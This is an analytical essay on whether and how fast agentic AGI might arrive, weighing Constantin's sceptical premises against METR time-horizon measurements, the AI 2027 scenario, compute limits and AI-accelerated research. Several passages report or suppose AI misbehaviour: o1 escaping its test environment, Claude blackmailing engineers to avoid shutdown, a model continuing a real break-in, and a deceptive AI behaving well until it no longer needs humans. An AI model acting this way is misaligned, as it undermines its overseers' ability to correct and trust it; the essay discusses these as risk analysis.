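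Another reader thought that if a system acts like a superintelligent agent, it doesn't matter whether it has goals of its own. Meadows replied only that "not fundamentally impossible" is a very low standard, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. Others argued that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it continues to exist. Meadows agreed that this applies to agents but denied that language models would become agents.

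His follow-up also lists the minimum an agent needs: a standing reward signal, a lasting state for pursuing objectives, and a way of acting on the world to bring it closer to the state the agent prefers. None of these requires the agent to be mortal. A language model with stored notes and access to a computer has the second and third, and a written assignment that it rereads at each step partly serves as the first. Meadows eventually called his view a "strong hunch".

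### How long a task?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how well LLM agents carry out assigned goals. An LLM agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools and memory. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and related fields, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In one form, the curve is

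P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in the original paper. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave about 110 minutes for o3. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached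 about 12 hours by early March and that her forecast already looked much too low.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, which models have since done.

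A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To succeed, a model must therefore keep an assigned goal through a series of setbacks, at least for the length of the task. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that success across a wide enough range of such tasks would also require a world model.

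*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* gives some support to Soares's claim. It describes simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a 0.95 correlation with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. But newer models are better at almost everything, so many pairs of tests would be highly correlated.

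METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, unlike most work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

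In earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automated checks. Some of these failures may come from agents settling for a first attempt, which would be partly a failure of persistence, but poor judgment could explain them just as well.

Agents have improved quickly at tasks where success is easy to check. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in roughly a year. The second figure is uncertain, but even the bottom of its confidence interval is more than six times the first. Constantin's claim that the field couldn't build machines that pursue goals coherently is now false for assigned goals of this kind. The tests don't cover goals that last for years or that must persist when the agent's model of the world changes.

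### Goals that nobody assigned

An agent can think of a surprising step without having a goal of its own. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. o1 came up with that step itself, but did so to complete the task people had set. Meadows makes a stronger version of this point about an experiment in which Claude blackmailed engineers who were threatening to shut it down. He says the researchers had prompted Claude to act out such a part, and afterwards closed the session without any trouble. If he is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude wants to survive. The blackmail would still do harm if a similar prompt turned up by accident in a system with real access.

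A harmless assignment could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a company's network and tell it that everything is simulated, but a mistake in the set-up has connected the model to the internet. The model might discount the evidence that the company is real and continue the task, without trying to hide anything.

Such a model could cause damage without originating a goal, simply by keeping an assigned one when the facts that were supposed to make it harmless were false. A sensible person who discovered that the supposedly simulated company was real would see that the assignment now meant something different, and would stop. This would somewhat resemble de Blanc's crisis, except that the model would fail by holding on to its task, whereas Constantin expected machines to lose theirs. The possibility slightly weakens her first premise, since a persistent model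 with no goals of its own could still carry out a break-in, if not a catastrophe.

There is little evidence on whether models can originate goals. METR told the models what to do, so its results can't show whether a model would settle on an aim by itself, and Constantin still doubted in her later post that any current model had agency in the full sense. A real test would leave a model without an assignment for a long time and look for an aim that it kept returning to. Even then, a model trained on so much writing about ambitious people might only be imitating them. That distinction would matter a good deal to Meadows, but less to people whose interests conflicted with the model's aim.

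## Who would build it, how fast, and why Constantin changed her mind

Constantin thought the field was not on course to build an agent, partly because of researchers' career incentives. Machine-learning researchers win jobs and reputations by making existing kinds of network a bit better, so she described "armies" of them making quick, incremental progress. She didn't expect their work to lead to agentic AGI, which she thought would take mavericks willing to spend years on ideas the rest of the field ignored.

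If so, preventing agentic AGI meant stopping very few people. They usually write their ideas down, so others could find them and talk to them individually. Constantin thought it might be "remarkably tractable" to persuade a handful of them not to try too hard to get their theories noticed, provided AI's supporters and critics stayed on speaking terms.

One early reader found this hopeful but expected AI to attract so much money that top researchers would be working on related questions within fifteen years anyway. The plan also becomes less likely to work as the number of people who could find the missing idea grows. If there are 20 such people and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to drop it, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a lone holdout would still need money and computers.

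### When language models do the research

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months. The best-known story of one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), does not depend on mavericks. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose agents in 2025 still bungle simple errands. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. By mid-2027, these AIs make its research progress about ten times as fast. They then produce a superhuman AI researcher and, by the end of the year, a misaligned superintelligence. The story also has a second, more hopeful ending.

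This story is compatible with Constantin's first two premises. Its danger comes from machines that pursue their own goals, and it doesn't assume that an agent could work without a world model or causal reasoning. It conflicts with her third premise, but only indirectly. OpenBrain's early systems can help find whatever is missing without being full agents themselves, as long as they are good enough at writing code and running experiments, where a computer can check much of the work. So language models could lead to agentic AGI even if no language model could ever become one.

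In the story, the social obstacle also disappears, because copies of a model have no careers to protect and a company with enough chips can set a thousand of them to work on an unfashionable idea.

Some of this has begun to happen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. At twice the usual pace, a year's progress takes six months, compared with about five weeks at OpenBrain's tenfold pace.

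The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even so, it had a large effect on the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, whose dates had already moved later and then earlier again. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 percent. At the 65 percent rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved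 his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Roughly, they mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They read the report as implying that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November.

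When something that unlikely seems to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model, but reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with it. Their case for 2027 doesn't rest on METR alone, since several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Still, one heavily redacted report can move their forecast by more than a year, so the date it gives isn't reliable. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is much firmer, and it is enough to weaken the claim that ordinary research won't lead to anything dangerous.

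### Chips and customs

A shortage of computing power could slow all this down, and Constantin had looked closely at that possibility. In "The Transistor Cliff", written for Asterisk's *03*, the magazine's 2023 issue on AI, she asked what would happen to AI if chips stopped improving. The computation that goes into a training run is

*C* = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

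where utilisation is the share of the time that the processors spend calculating. The largest runs already took months, so further growth had to come mainly from more processors or faster ones. She gave transistors less than a decade of further shrinking, for two separate reasons. Heat makes a small enough switch flip at random, and light can't etch details much finer than its own wavelength.

Memory looked worse, because over 20 years peak speed had increased 90,000-fold, while the rate at which processors could exchange data with their main memory had increased only 30-fold. A six-month training run might spend about two and a half months moving data. Constantin calculated that if memory kept improving at the same rate, the computation in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, whereas the trend in AI at the time pointed to 631-fold growth by 2030. She described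 this as a world that gets GPT-5 in 2040. Her limits should probably be about twice as high, because she allowed the time spent moving data to double, but they would still be far below the trend.

OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, although the name doesn't show how much computation went into it. In any case, this was only her pessimistic scenario. She also listed ways around the limit, such as FlashAttention, a method that tripled the training speed of one older model by accessing memory less often. At the end of the article, she acknowledged that once scaling ended, AI progress might stagnate or might speed up because of better algorithms. Her view of hardware was therefore less reassuring than her view of agency.

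*AI 2027* relies on better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress. If the supply of chips stopped growing and algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI would improve at 0.5 × 10 = 5 times its old pace. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. If they are right, AI would have to help build more chip factories first, and a takeoff would last decades.

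For now, the evidence is against the sceptics. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But a company could have enough chips to test twice as many ideas and still have too few to test ten times as many.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue instead that adoption will be slow, because firms, hospitals and governments take a long time to reorganise their work around an invention. The forecaster Jonathan Mann made a similar assumption in the same issue of Asterisk, using the average programmer's four years in a job to estimate how long business practices take to change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will start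 improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn any calculation about what it can't do.

Slow adoption would limit how soon AI changes hospitals, but it would do much less to slow an AI company that uses its own models in its research, because the company has to reorganise only itself.

### One missing idea

Progress toward agentic AGI would not necessarily be slow, even if Constantin was right that no amount of work on language models, by people or machines, leads to an agent.

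A commenter on Constantin's later post agreed with much of her diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. When half asleep, the commenter can hold a conversation and answer simple questions, but can't do any maths and remembers nothing afterwards. The commenter thought language models reproduce roughly this part of the mind, and do it far better than people do. The commenter also thought agency would take an algorithmic breakthrough, and expected superhuman AGI less than five years after that.

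Five years may even be an overestimate. Whoever found the missing idea could combine it with networks that already see, talk and write code, and run it in data centres built for language models. The longer the industry spends on the wrong approach, the more chips will be available when someone finds the right one. An idea that made learning much more efficient would also avoid most of the limits described in "The Transistor Cliff".

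There is a precedent for delay. Researchers had popularised the standard method of training neural networks by 1986, but a network trained this way did not win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012. However, part of that wait was for faster chips and larger datasets, which now exist.

A sudden breakthrough might also be more dangerous than the takeoff in *AI 2027*, where people at least have a few years to study clumsy agents. If agency depends on an idea nobody has had yet, safety researchers can't test their methods on agentic AI beforehand, and what they learn from language models may not carry over. Someone could therefore accept all three of Constantin's premises and still expect a takeoff with very little warning, because the premises support her estimate of when agentic AGI would come but have little bearing on how fast things would move afterward.

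### If it comes late

Delay alone doesn't make AGI safer when it comes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of agentic AGI is 5 percent within ten years and 60 percent within fifty, and that it leads to catastrophe half the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 2.5 percent over ten years and 30 percent over fifty.

Her answer was that delay leaves time, and that only a few people would need persuading. Time could make a great difference. If it allowed researchers to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 10 percent for any AGI that arrives after the first ten years, the fifty-year risk would be

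0.05 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.08

or 8 percent instead of 30. Persuasion would reduce the 55 percent chance of a later arrival as well. If it cut that chance in half, the total would be a little over 5 percent.

But someone has to do the work that produces these reductions. People who believe AGI is fifty years away are less likely to spend the next ten preparing for it, and the essay's title did not encourage them to. The second part of Constantin's answer assumed that the dreamers were few and obscure, and she soon abandoned that assumption.

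### "Rethinking AI"

Constantin wrote "Rethinking AI" probably in June 2024, in a week when she was going to LessOnline and Manifest, two gatherings where people argue a lot about AI. She still didn't feel worried, and she still sympathized mostly with AI developers rather than with activists who wanted regulation. But she no longer believed that the industry lacked a route to real intelligence. She now thought it would probably create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are" sooner or later, though she gave no new date.

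Almost all her reasons for changing her mind were about people and money. She cited no experiment in which a language model had shown causal understanding or kept a goal through a change of ontology. She had lost confidence that the limits of existing methods meant the field wouldn't develop these abilities.

Robots were the clearest case. Constantin had thought that nobody would pay to develop ones that learn, because even ordinary industrial robots were common only in electronics and car factories, and chatbots were an easier way to make money. Then Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million for a general-purpose robot model. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li was also starting a company to work on spatial reasoning. Constantin said she felt "a little silly". The investments contradicted her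 prediction, although they don't prove that the robots will work.

She had also assumed that working engineers discussed learning rates while only dreamers discussed AGI, and that an engineer who took up AGI would ruin their career. But Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded an AGI company. And she had met seemingly insightful people who wanted to build "true" AGI, which she had thought no insightful person would want.

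That last assumption looks worse in late 2026. In September, Fortune (2026) described a post in which OpenAI set out how far it had automated AI research. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is still working toward that goal even though it understands the danger.

### Selection by markets

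Constantin based her old view of progress on technologies that people had neglected or stopped working on for years, such as widespread nuclear power, gene therapy and molecular nanotechnology, even though they seemed possible and valuable. She concluded that people are mostly lazy, cliquish and short-sighted, and that we shouldn't expect anyone to do something just because it is worth doing.

She decided that she had overlooked selection. When an enormous reward goes to whichever group builds the most powerful technology, it doesn't matter much if most groups are lazy. Suppose 100 groups each have a 3 percent chance of trying the right approach. The chance that at least one of them tries it is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. Persuading the dreamers would have worked only if it succeeded with every one of them, since one exception is enough in a market.

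She therefore no longer thought that being too hard, too expensive or too weird would permanently stop something sufficiently lucrative, "absent prohibition by force". Of her old examples, nuclear power and gene therapy fit this view, since governments restricted both. Nanotechnology fits less well, because no law stopped it; it probably stalled because nobody could make money from the early stages. AI companies can make money from early stages, because each better model brings in customers, so AI fits her argument much better than most technologies do.

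Her Tesla example is weaker. She believed Tesla had the most advanced self-driving cars on the market, and thought its decision to rely on cameras alone, without the laser sensors most rivals used, showed that a harder, more ambitious approach could pay off. But Waymo, which uses laser sensors, was already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

At its strongest, the argument shows that somebody will probably get the money to try a promising idea. It doesn't show that the idea will work, or when. That is still enough to undermine a premise about what the field was on course to do. The argument also has an awkward political consequence, because if neither difficulty nor conscience reliably stops people from building a lucrative technology, laws are the main thing left that could. Constantin didn't draw that conclusion, and she didn't have to, because she had not yet decided whether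 AGI would be dangerous.

### Mice and test tubes

Constantin's continued insistence on physical experiments had some basis in her own experience. Her former longevity nonprofit tested a Soviet-era claim on mice and found that ground-up pineal glands don't make them live longer, according to her profile on Newsletterly.

In her bet about AlphaFold, Constantin predicted that no drug will enter clinical trials unless somebody tested it in vitro, meaning outside a living body, before testing it on animals. She will probably win, but for reasons that have little to do with AI. A test in a dish costs much less than an animal study, so a sensible company would run one even if its model were nearly always right. Counting how many compounds chemists have to make and test for each one that works would reveal more. If that number fell from thousands to five, drug discovery would have changed completely,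 even though she would still win the bet.

The need for experiments doesn't offer much protection either. An AI that can't invent a working device from published papers could pay a laboratory to run the tests. This would take time and leave evidence, which would help anyone trying to stop it, but the AI would still learn what it needed.

She also still thought that robust self-protection required agency. She admitted she didn't fully understand agency, but now suggested that it might include awareness of one's own existence. This is vaguer than her 2023 position, because researchers can test whether a system predicts the effects of its actions, but there is no agreed test for whether it is aware that it exists. The example of the paperclip-making machine also suggests that self-protection may not need such awareness.

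### What would AGI do?

Once Constantin accepted that AGI was probably coming, she began to consider what it would do, a subject she had long avoided. Nobody could observe this in advance, so any answer would have to come from reasoning from first principles, which she trusted less than evidence. She warned that people may not have enough information to do more than guess, even about whether they are all going to die.

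Constantin wanted to know how likely an alien mind is to have goals incompatible with human life, or with any descendants we would be glad to have. She also wondered whether the rigidity that makes a "wrapper-mind" deadly, with its whole intelligence serving a single fixed goal, might also make it bad at coping with the real world. This idea is close to de Blanc's ontological crisis, and it is no more reassuring, for the same reason.

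Constantin's remaining question was whether the market forces that favour powerful AI might also favour friendly AI, since people won't keep buying a product that harms them. This is partly right, because customers do drop models that lie to them or wreck their files. But customers can judge only the behaviour they see, and a machine that had its own goals and understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed them.
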